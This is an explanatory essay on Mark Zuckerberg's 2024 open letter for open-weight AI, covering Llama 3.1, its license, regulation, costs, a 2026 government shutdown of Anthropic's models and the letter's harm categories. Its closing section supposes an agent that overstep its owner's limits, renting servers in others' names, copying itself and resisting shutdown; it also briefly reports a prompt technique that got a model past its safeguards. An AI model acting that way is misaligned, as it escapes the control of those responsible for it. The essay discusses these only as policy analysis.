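# Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open-source AI is safer and better for everyone

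## What Meta published in July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Llama 3.1 405B and let anyone download it. Llama is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on the same kind of program. On the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that giving such models away is good for software developers, Meta and the world, and safer than keeping them private. Meta's main rivals, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, kept their best models private. OpenAI had done so partly because it feared the harm that more powerful systems might do if anyone could use them.

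The model is long out of date, but Zuckerberg and others still make the argument. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in August 2026 making the case again, this time against Chinese competition. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies had signed a letter a few weeks earlier repeating his claim that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, and Anthropic had answered it within three days.

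### Weights, downloads and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers it learns in training that determine what it writes in reply to an input. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

A developer can keep that file on its own computers and sell access over the internet, which makes the model closed. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it goes to OpenAI's machines, which run the model and return an answer, so OpenAI can watch how people use its models and bar those who abuse them. A developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. The programmer Simon Willison mentions in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that he had already run a model with 70 billion weights on his own Mac. Meta does not see what users type into a copy of its model on their own computers, and it cannot take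 the copy back.

The largest Llama is too big for most people's hardware. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, Casey Newton expected most developers to rent it from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. They would use this open-weight model over the internet much as they would a closed one, but several companies compete to host it, and a customer can still download the file and leave.

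Developers who have the weights can also fine-tune or distill a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behavior. Developers had already fine-tuned an earlier Llama into a medical model that helps guide clinical decisions. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Meta distilled its laptop-sized Muse Glimmer models of 2026 from its larger model, Muse Spark.

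Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released with Llama 3.1, is a separate model that screens both what a user types and what the main model writes back. Whoever runs Llama can choose whether to use Llama Guard 3, whether they are a bank offering Llama to its customers or a person running it at home.

### The release

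Meta published models in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Each came in a version trained only on general text and a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the work. Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. This took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as for the largest Llama 2.

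Meta presented the 405B model as the first open model at the frontier, meaning about as capable as the best in existence. By Meta's own figures, it scored 96.8 percent on grade-school math problems, compared with 96.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 96.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a harder test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 51.1, compared with 53.6 for GPT-4o and 59.4 for Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected early users' reactions in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* and found that they mostly considered it slightly worse than those two in practice. It was still close enough to change the debate, which until then had mostly been about releasing models well behind the best.

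Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) also announced a license change that let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, including through distillation. It said more than 25 partners, including Amazon, Nvidia and Google Cloud, would offer services for the models from the first day.

### The letter

Zuckerberg begins with operating systems. The big technology companies once each built a closed version of Unix, and then Linux overtook them all. Linux is open-source software: anyone may use, study, change and share its source code for any purpose. It won at first because it was cheap and easy to modify, he writes, and later because it had become more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals. He expects AI to go the same way, and he predicted that from 2025 Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. (Meta borrows the phrase "open source" from this history, though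 critics dispute its right to the name because the Llama license restricts some uses.)

He next lists what developers tell him they need. They want to train, fine-tune and distill their own models, avoid lock-in (dependence on one supplier that is costly to leave), keep sensitive data off other companies' servers, run models cheaply, and invest in whatever will be the long-term standard. He told an interviewer that running the 405B model would be about 50 percent cheaper than running GPT-4.

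In the part on Meta, Zuckerberg writes mostly about Apple. Meta's apps reach people through the iPhone, where Apple takes a cut of revenue and decides which features may ship. He does not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He adds that Meta, unlike OpenAI, does not rely on selling access to models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing Llama for free costs it little revenue while putting pressure on companies that charge for their models.

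Only then does he come to the world at large. Open models, he writes, will spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The safety argument follows, and it runs in five steps:

1. Harm from AI is of two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm that those running a system did not intend, such as bad health advice; intentional harm is what a bad actor sets out to cause. Most of what people fear, including most of the catastrophic scenarios, is unintentional.
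2. Open models are safer against unintentional harm, because many people can examine them and correct their faults, as happens with open-source software.
3. For intentional harm, the starting point is whether a model helps a bad actor more than a search engine already does. Developers can test for this before release.
4. If models do come to give individuals new ways of doing harm, governments and large institutions can hold them in check, because they have more computing power. This works as long as everyone has models of a similar generation.
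5. Closing the weights would not keep them from a hostile state such as China, which is good at espionage and would steal them. It would mainly shut out startups, universities and small businesses.

Each step of the argument covers a different case. The comparison with a search engine fits the models of 2024, which added little to the harm a patient person could do with information from the internet. Zuckerberg concedes that this may change, and if it does, he relies on large defenders having more computers. China is also a large actor with many computers, so there he argues instead that it could steal closed models anyway. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the next. For example, someone may agree that Llama 3.1 added nothing to a search engine and still doubt that defenders will keep their advantage over people with much stronger models.

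### The laws in the background

TIME called the letter "a deft political move". It reported that several bills before lawmakers that summer would have limited what companies like Meta could release, and that many of the investors who praised Zuckerberg had been campaigning against such rules for weeks.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was already in force (Federal Register, 2023). It required companies to tell the government about the most powerful models they were training, including the results of safety tests, who possessed the weights, and how they protected them. A company cannot effectively protect weights once it has put them online. The requirement began at 10²⁶ training operations, and Llama 3.1 405B used a little over a third of that, so it was not covered. The order also told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, according to NTIA,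 the department's telecommunications agency. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, was among those who thought these measures laid the groundwork for outlawing open models. This was one of his reasons for endorsing Donald Trump the week before the letter appeared. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

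California's Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models costing over $100 million to train, worried the industry more. Lacourt (2024), in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, describes its terms as of that July. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, report incidents, be able to shut its model down, and give reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage. The shutdown requirement covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", which seems to exclude copies on other people's machines. Meta still opposed the bill. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

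The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google, the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders also objected to the bill. By Mowshowitz's reading, Llama 3.1 405B was too small for the bill to cover, but the bill presumably would have covered a large Llama 4, so Meta was defending its next releases more than this one. The state senate had passed the bill in May, and an assembly committee approved it on 2 July, three weeks before the letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

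The ENFORCE Act would have let the US Commerce Department control exports of AI systems, as it already did for advanced chips. Its sponsor, Michael McCaul, promised that it would not affect open-source models (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). Civil-liberties groups did not think the bill's text guaranteed this. The ACLU (2024) and three other organizations wrote to the committee that anything online is available abroad, so publishing a model counts as exporting it. Export law exempts published software if its makers don't restrict people from passing it on, but a model whose license limits its use, as Llama's does, might not qualify. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas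 Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*.

### The wider campaign and its reception

On the same day as the letter, Meta also published *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a post about its safety work. Meta described how its staff and outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and how it tested whether the model would help people plan chemical or biological attacks more than the internet does. It reported no "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

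In Cheung's (2024) *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg also said he hoped Llama would become the standard for AI, as Linux did for operating systems, and called Apple's restrictions "a little bit soul-crushing". He put more emphasis on China in a Bloomberg interview that the Daily Maverick (2024) carried. He said it was unrealistic to expect the United States ever to be years ahead of China, but that even a lead of some months could compound into a clear advantage.

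In August, Zuckerberg and Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, made the case for open-source AI in Europe in an article for *The Economist*, which Meta republished as *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024). They objected to "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" and complained that European privacy regulators could not agree on how to apply their own law. They wrote that because of this uncertainty, Meta would not release its upcoming image-reading Llama model in the EU. They defined open-source AI as models whose weights are public under a permissive license, a looser standard than the one Linux meets. By July 2025 Zuckerberg sounded more cautious, writing that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

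The technology world received the letter warmly. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, recommended it as a good summary of the case for open AI. Elon Musk, who had been publicly feuding with Zuckerberg, replied to Karpathy that "Zuck does deserve credit for open-sourcing". NDTV devoted an article to the remark, *"Impressive": Elon Musk Praises Mark Zuckerberg In Rare Exchange* (2024). Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and many venture capitalists joined in the praise.

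The critics came mostly from AI safety and security. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked Zuckerberg's trust in defenders and his reasoning about China. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, questioned whether large actors are benevolent. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research studies how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Lennart Heim, an AI and security researcher, disputed the claim about theft. Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, went through the whole letter and rejected most of it.

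Several of these people accepted the release of the model, which almost nobody thought dangerous, but disputed the general rule that Zuckerberg drew from it. Heim thought the release beneficial, and Mowshowitz expected its direct effects to be good. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had looked forward to the model and praised it, warned that releasing a frontier model would soon become irresponsible. Newton found Zuckerberg's arguments "sound enough today" but was less sure of them for systems that can reason and carry out plans.

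## What developers gained and what Meta kept

A company that downloads a model can keep using it, whereas paid access to a closed model lasts only as long as the seller allows. Most of what Zuckerberg promises developers follows from this difference. Even Mowshowitz, who rejected most of the letter, granted that open models offer advantages in cost, privacy and freedom of action. The stronger objections to this part of the letter came from supporters of open-source software, who questioned how much Meta had really given away.

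### Building on the model and keeping data at home

In Zuckerberg's account, developers want to train, fine-tune and distill their own models because they need small ones for phones and large ones for complicated jobs. The Llama 3.1 license removed an obstacle to this. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison of the two licenses, shows that Meta deleted its ban on using Llama to improve other language models.

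That gave the 405B model a use even where GPT-4o wrote better answers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not want customers to train other models on their models' answers. Mowshowitz expected developers to use the 405B model mainly to write training data for fine-tuning smaller models. He worried that a model good for building other models would chiefly help those who were behind. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning in 2024, but the fine-tuned model stayed on OpenAI's servers.

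Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with models they hold themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open-source software, so it has a reason to present these models favorably. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. It works without a signal, which a closed model reached over the internet could not do. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

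Llama also lets organizations keep their data private. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company can run the model in its own building. Closed companies, meanwhile, have found a reason to keep more of their customers' data. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customer data to be retained for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A closed company has to look at what customers type to watch for abuse, so it cannot offer both perfect privacy and close monitoring. Customers who run a downloaded model get that privacy, but nobody monitors their use for abuse.

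Most developers rent an open model from a hosting company, so their data goes to the host, though they can at least choose which one. Those who run the model themselves must also secure it. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle, second only to the cost of computing. Closed vendors usually provide the security and health-privacy paperwork that corporate auditors ask for. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to choose an open model only for organizations with the staff to run one.

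### Half the price of GPT-4o

Alyssa Vance, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, "laughed out loud" at Zuckerberg's claim that developers can run the 405B model themselves for about half the cost of using GPT-4o. She replied that achieving this requires millions of dollars of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team, some little-known Meta software and dozens of simultaneous users at every hour of the year. The developer also can't be one of the largest technology companies, because the license excludes them.

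Her point about constant use is the important one, because a server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. OpenAI charges by the amount of text, so a customer pays nothing while its users are asleep. If the half-price figure is right for hardware at full load, each answer costs the same as OpenAI's when the server runs at half load, and five times as much when it runs at a tenth. Engineers' salaries are an additional cost, and they don't fall when use does.

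Running the largest Llama model also takes a lot of hardware. Stored at one byte each, its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, which is more than five of the best Nvidia chips of the time could hold. When Mowshowitz asked the 70-billion-weight Llama how to set up the larger model, it wrongly answered that 16 gigabytes would be enough.

He thought the comparison also favored Llama because OpenAI and Anthropic had built GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be fast and cheap. He guessed that Claude cost about as much to run as the 70B Llama. Someone who wanted good answers over the internet had little reason to switch from those models. The reasons he could imagine for choosing the 405B model were to keep data private, avoid depending on a supplier, use the raw version without Meta's further training, or do things, harmless or harmful, that closed companies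 forbid.

Vance described a developer who hosts the model alone. A hosting company can meet her conditions easily because it has the engineers, and the combined traffic of its many customers keeps its machines busy. Competition among hosts has passed the savings on to most developers. By Mozilla's figures, on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, at 30 percent of the price. The price of the cheapest model at the level of the original GPT-4 had fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. Open models don't explain all of that drop, since chips and software improved for everyone. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between two and almost five, though its customers could look for another host because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

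Vance's doubts about developers running models themselves have held up better than Zuckerberg's figure. In the same survey, 27 percent of developers complained of infrastructure or computing costs, 24 percent of maintenance and 23 percent of difficult deployment. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tools rather than small budgets, because large companies did no better with open models than small ones.

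### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In discussing lock-in, Zuckerberg warned that a closed supplier can change the model, alter the terms of use, or stop serving its customers entirely. In 2024 this worry was mostly hypothetical. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers experienced all three within a month, although the company had not wanted any of them.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of approved partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, it received a US government export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According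 to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers reported a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that other models on sale could find the same flaws. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the order. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce".

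Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an added filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to pay for it separately.

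A shutdown like this could not have cut off a company running Llama on its own servers. The US government could have told Meta to take down the download page and American cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but the copies already on customers' machines would have kept working. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers cannot rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 percent.

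The episode is still weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did OpenAI's and Google's. A customer whose software could switch between models only had to use the next best one for nineteen days. Open weights let developers leave a host, but they still have to prepare for the move. A customer who rents an open model from one American host, and has built everything around that host's tools, might have suffered as much from a similar order.

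Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about the same permanence, arguing that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released. In June 2026 the power to withdraw a model was used to carry out a decision that Anthropic considered bad. Someone who expects that a model will one day need to be withdrawn for good reason will see the same nineteen days as an argument for closed models.

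### The license and the name "open source"

Meta released the finished weights but kept the training data and most of the means of making them. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, found that "nothing is known about the data used for training or fine-tuning" Llama 3.1. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, an AI safety researcher who believes strongly in free software, argued in a reply within days of the letter that the equivalent of source code is the training software and data. He considered the weights closer to a compiled program, which people can run and tinker with but not rebuild.

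Meta also attached conditions to the weights. The license, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* reproduces it, contains these:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse.
- Anyone who offers a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama".
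- Users must obey Meta's acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden purposes.
- Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property loses the license.
- Meta may end the license of anyone who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model.

The user limit first appeared with Llama 2. Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a move "to lock out rivals", naming TikTok's owner ByteDance, and said it fit poorly with Meta's generous tone. The limit counts users only as of the release date, so a startup that grows past 700 million users later can keep the model it has. Farrugia-Roberts pointed out that Meta could move the cutoff date forward with every new generation. Meta did so in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which repeats the clause and counts users at the Llama 4 release.

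He worried more about the use policy. Most of its bans, such as those on human trafficking and weapons, seemed reasonable to him. But some were very broad, including one on operating transportation technology, and Meta decides whether they cover doubtful cases. The license refers to the policy by its web address, and he wondered whether Meta could change the policy later. The clause about lawsuits made him suspect that Meta was hiding its training data because its right to use that data was unsettled.

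The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, concluded from these terms that Llama is not open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which addressed Llama 2, it welcomed the wider access but described what Meta offered as "resources available to some users under some conditions". *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* extended the verdict to the Llama 3 series. Open-source software must be free to use for any purpose, and its license may not discriminate against persons or groups or rule out fields of work. Llama fails all of these requirements, and the Free Software Foundation, an older organization with a similar mission, reached the same conclusion about Llama 3.1. Later versions of the license also exclude people in the European Union.

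One possible defense is that the old definition concerns source code and fits a file of numbers badly. A participant in the initiative's forum suggested in *Case-in-Point* that Zuckerberg might mean something else by the term. The defense has some merit on the missing data, because practice there is unsettled. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the account of its data that the initiative's newer definition for AI requires. Fuller openness is possible, though. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) names several developers who publish data and code along with weights, including the research institute Ai2 and the group EleutherAI. The defense also doesn't justify the conditions on use, because a rule about who may run a program means the same thing whether the program is code or weights.

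These conditions matter little to most developers. A small company that wants to build a customer-service tool can live with displaying a badge and obeying a list of forbidden purposes, and people who intend to break the rules will ignore them. Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect the conditions to stop anyone, "especially those overseas including in China". The name "open source" matters more to Zuckerberg's argument, because he relies on the record of Linux, whose users have rights that Llama's users lack. If Meta had lost its enthusiasm for Linux, for example, users could have kept developing it from the source code.

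### Waiting for the next base model

Farrugia-Roberts's main objection was that Llama's users cannot make its successor, whereas the people who took up Linux could change any part of it and make the next version themselves. Llama's users can fine-tune, distill and prompt the model that Meta gives them, but, as he put it, nobody gets from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning. A new base model has to go through the main stage of training again, and for that they would need Meta's data, tools and computers.

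Computing power may be the hardest part to share. Training the Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost nearly $80 million even at a rent of two dollars per chip per hour. Publishing the data and code would not make that affordable for volunteers. Farrugia-Roberts admitted that this might make a truly free frontier model impossible, because whoever can spend the most will always be able to train a bigger one.

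Zuckerberg argued that businesses fear a closed supplier will change its terms or stop serving them. One critic asked why they would be safer trusting Meta, which could do the same with the next Llama whenever Zuckerberg changed his mind.

If Meta stops publishing its models, Llama users lose only future improvements, whereas a customer who loses access to a closed model loses what it has already built on. This advantage shrinks with time, because a two-year-old model is obsolete in this field. In the letter, Zuckerberg invites developers to invest in a standard for the long term, and they would expect that standard to keep improving.

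Meta kept its strongest models closed in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that in August Meta published the weights of the laptop-sized Muse Glimmer and offered developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone who had counted on a frontier Llama every year was let down, but they could switch to the better open models that other companies, most of them Chinese, were publishing by then. Users of open models turned out to depend on some rich company being willing to give away its work. That is safer than depending on Meta alone, but it leaves them much less independent than Linux users.

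### Who profits from openness

If the supply of open models depends on companies' goodwill, their reasons for releasing them matter. Zuckerberg was frank about his, starting with his quarrel with Apple. The technology writer M.G. Siegler read the whole letter as an attack on Apple in the style of Steve Jobs, who had also published his "thoughts" when he wanted to influence an industry. Siegler had found an earlier Zuckerberg pitch too obviously self-serving and thought this one was better done.

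Zuckerberg argued that Llama could escape the kind of control Apple exerts only if many companies used it, so that chipmakers and toolmakers would adapt their products to it. Meta had taken this approach before, when it published its server designs and suppliers adopted them as a standard, which he said saved the company billions of dollars. If language models become cheap, Meta's costs fall, but OpenAI can no longer charge much for its main product.

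The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that some skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a strong model. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2026 that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

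Zuckerberg writes that free models undercut companies that sell access to theirs, and that this is one reason several of them lobby governments against open source. The investor Bill Gurley made a similar accusation in July 2026, when Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending open weights. He said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Anthropic also had a recent grievance, because the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

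The charge has some merit, but it is a poor guide to how companies behave. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, yet The Next Web reported that both signed the July letter over a single weekend. Google and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei spent years warning against publishing frontier weights before anyone distilled Fable. The Next Web fairly described his position as coherent and "extremely convenient", and nobody has seen what Anthropic would argue if openness were profitable for it.

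In 2024 Meta was behind its competitors, didn't sell access to its models, and favored giving its best ones away. By August 2026 it was offering developers access to a model whose weights it had not released. This weakened one reason Zuckerberg had given to trust Meta's openness, that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." The change fits the view that money drove the original policy but doesn't prove that view, since a company may also grow more cautious as its models grow more capable.

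Meta's self-interest matters for judging whether it will keep publishing its weights. Zuckerberg's reasons why openness suited Meta also implied when it no longer would, and a developer planning ten years ahead could have drawn that conclusion in 2024. Self-interest doesn't settle whether published weights are dangerous, because a self-interested claim can be true.

### The forecasts

Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He also predicted that Llama 3.1 would be the point when most developers began to use mainly open-source models.

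The prediction about Llama failed. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered a version tuned to please voters, and the site's operators later said it should have made this clearer. Llama 3.1 is the last Llama model in the timeline of key open models by Lambert, who follows the field closely. The later entries come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, with one from OpenAI. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Meta "has struggled to keep up" with its closed rivals.

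Open models in general have stayed close behind closed ones without overtaking them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as each open model on an index from Artificial Analysis to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind the closed frontier |
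|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Zuckerberg wrote that many people saw open models advancing faster than closed ones. If that had continued, open models would have caught up and then taken the lead, as Linux did. Instead, the lag has risen and fallen, and Llama 3.1 was closer to the frontier than most of its successors. The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Closed companies may have had models this good for some time before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer.

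The 71 days start on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first closed model at or above Llama's level. Llama could still have been weaker than GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four tests and gave Llama 3.1 405B a score of 86, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. It judged that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December.

Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months from January 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months for October 2025. The lag also depends on the subject and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for computer hacking and defense in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open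 models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice.

Mozilla offers one piece of evidence for Zuckerberg's side. Using a calculation it describes as simplified, it estimated that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that were right and the pace held, open models would soon be ahead, but no index shows them ahead yet.

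His prediction about use held up better. In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. The survey does not show that most developers primarily use open models. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to the model a customer picks, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. That month an open model led the service in number of requests for the first time, after Google had held the top place for 51 weeks. However, OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, and its figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

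In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert offers an explanation for why so many developers use both open and closed models. Once an open model can do a job, the price of that job collapses. By then the best closed models can do something more valuable, so people, including Lambert, keep paying for them.

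## The division of harm into unintentional and intentional

Zuckerberg begins the letter's discussion of safety by dividing harm into two categories, unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm, he writes, is when an AI system may cause harm "even when it was not the intent of those running it". Intentional harm is when "a bad actor uses an AI model with the goal of causing harm".

His everyday example of unintentional harm is a model that gives bad health advice. In more futuristic cases, he says some people worry that models might copy themselves without anyone intending it, or "hyper-optimize goals to the detriment of humanity". A model that hyper-optimizes a goal pursues it so hard that it destroys things people care about but never wrote into the goal.

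Zuckerberg claims that unintentional harm "covers the majority of concerns people have around AI", from the influence of AI on its billions of users to most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity".

### What the division does for the argument

If public examination makes open models safer against unintentional harm, as Zuckerberg argues, and if unintentional harm is most of what people fear, then open models are safer against most of what people fear. He reaches this conclusion before discussing criminals or hostile governments. He writes that this is why most conversations about the safety of open-source AI focus on intentional harm, as if the larger category, unintentional harm, were already settled.

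But Zuckerberg is counting concerns, and a count is a poor measure of how dangerous each one is. Most concerns could be about unintentional harm even if most of the danger came from bad actors. For example, one pandemic engineered by a bad actor could do more damage than all the bad health advice that chatbots ever give.

Another weakness of the unintentional category is that it groups harms only by the fact that the people running the system did not want them. Heart attacks, floods and car crashes all cause deaths that nobody intended, but no single measure prevents them all. A model's bad health advice and its escape from human control may likewise need quite different remedies, so showing that public examination helps with bad advice does not show that it helps with escape.

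Mowshowitz overstated his objection to this part of the letter. He wrote that Zuckerberg leaves out catastrophic risk and doesn't even deny that it is a concern, but Zuckerberg briefly mentions it as a form of unintentional harm. Platformer quoted part of that sentence on the day of the launch, and Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that week that Zuckerberg's unintentional harm included loss-of-control scenarios. Mowshowitz's complaint that Zuckerberg never explains how openness would protect anyone from such a catastrophe is better supported. The letter offers only a general remark about transparency, which covers both runaway AI and bad health advice.

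### Where the cases fall

A chatbot that tells a parent to give a child too much painkiller fits the definition of unintentional harm, since neither the company nor the parent wanted the child to be hurt. Someone can notice the mistake and report it, and developers can correct the model. They will want to, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is bad for business.

A fraudster who uses a model to write messages impersonating a bank is nearly as easy to classify. Few people would object to calling him a bad actor, although his goal is money and the harm to his victims is only the means.

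A company might build a companionship app on an open-weight model, find that the model's safeguards annoy customers, and remove them to sell more subscriptions, knowing that a few lonely or suicidal users will probably suffer. The company doesn't aim to cause harm, so the harm is unintentional by the letter's definition. But outsiders who examine the model can't tell the company anything it doesn't already know, and the company prefers the model without the safeguards. Mowshowitz faulted the letter for ignoring such people, who want to run AI unsafely or won't give anything up for the safety of others.

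Zuckerberg could answer that a company that knowingly takes such a risk is causing intentional harm. Mowshowitz anticipated this answer and pointed out that if taking risks for reward counts as intentional, the category includes something that every corporation and government, including Meta, does to some degree. The category of unintentional harm would then shrink, and might no longer cover most of what people worry about. Criminal law in many American states deals with this problem by distinguishing harm that people cause purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The companionship company falls somewhere in the middle.

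A careless hobbyist raises a different difficulty. Suppose he sets up an agent, a model that carries out long computer tasks by itself, and tells it to make money online. He gives it his passwords and goes to bed. By morning it has rented servers in other people's names and copied itself onto them, and he can't shut it down. This harm is unintentional, and very close to Zuckerberg's own example of self-replication. But as with criminals, the number of people who have the model matters, because the more people run a capable agent, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless. If the agent depended on a closed model, the company selling access could at least cut it off.

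Wide access also means more people may discover the behavior in safe conditions and warn others. Which effect is larger depends on whether the warning reaches the hobbyist and he listens. This trade-off is hard to see in Zuckerberg's division, because he considers who should have powerful models only when he discusses bad actors.
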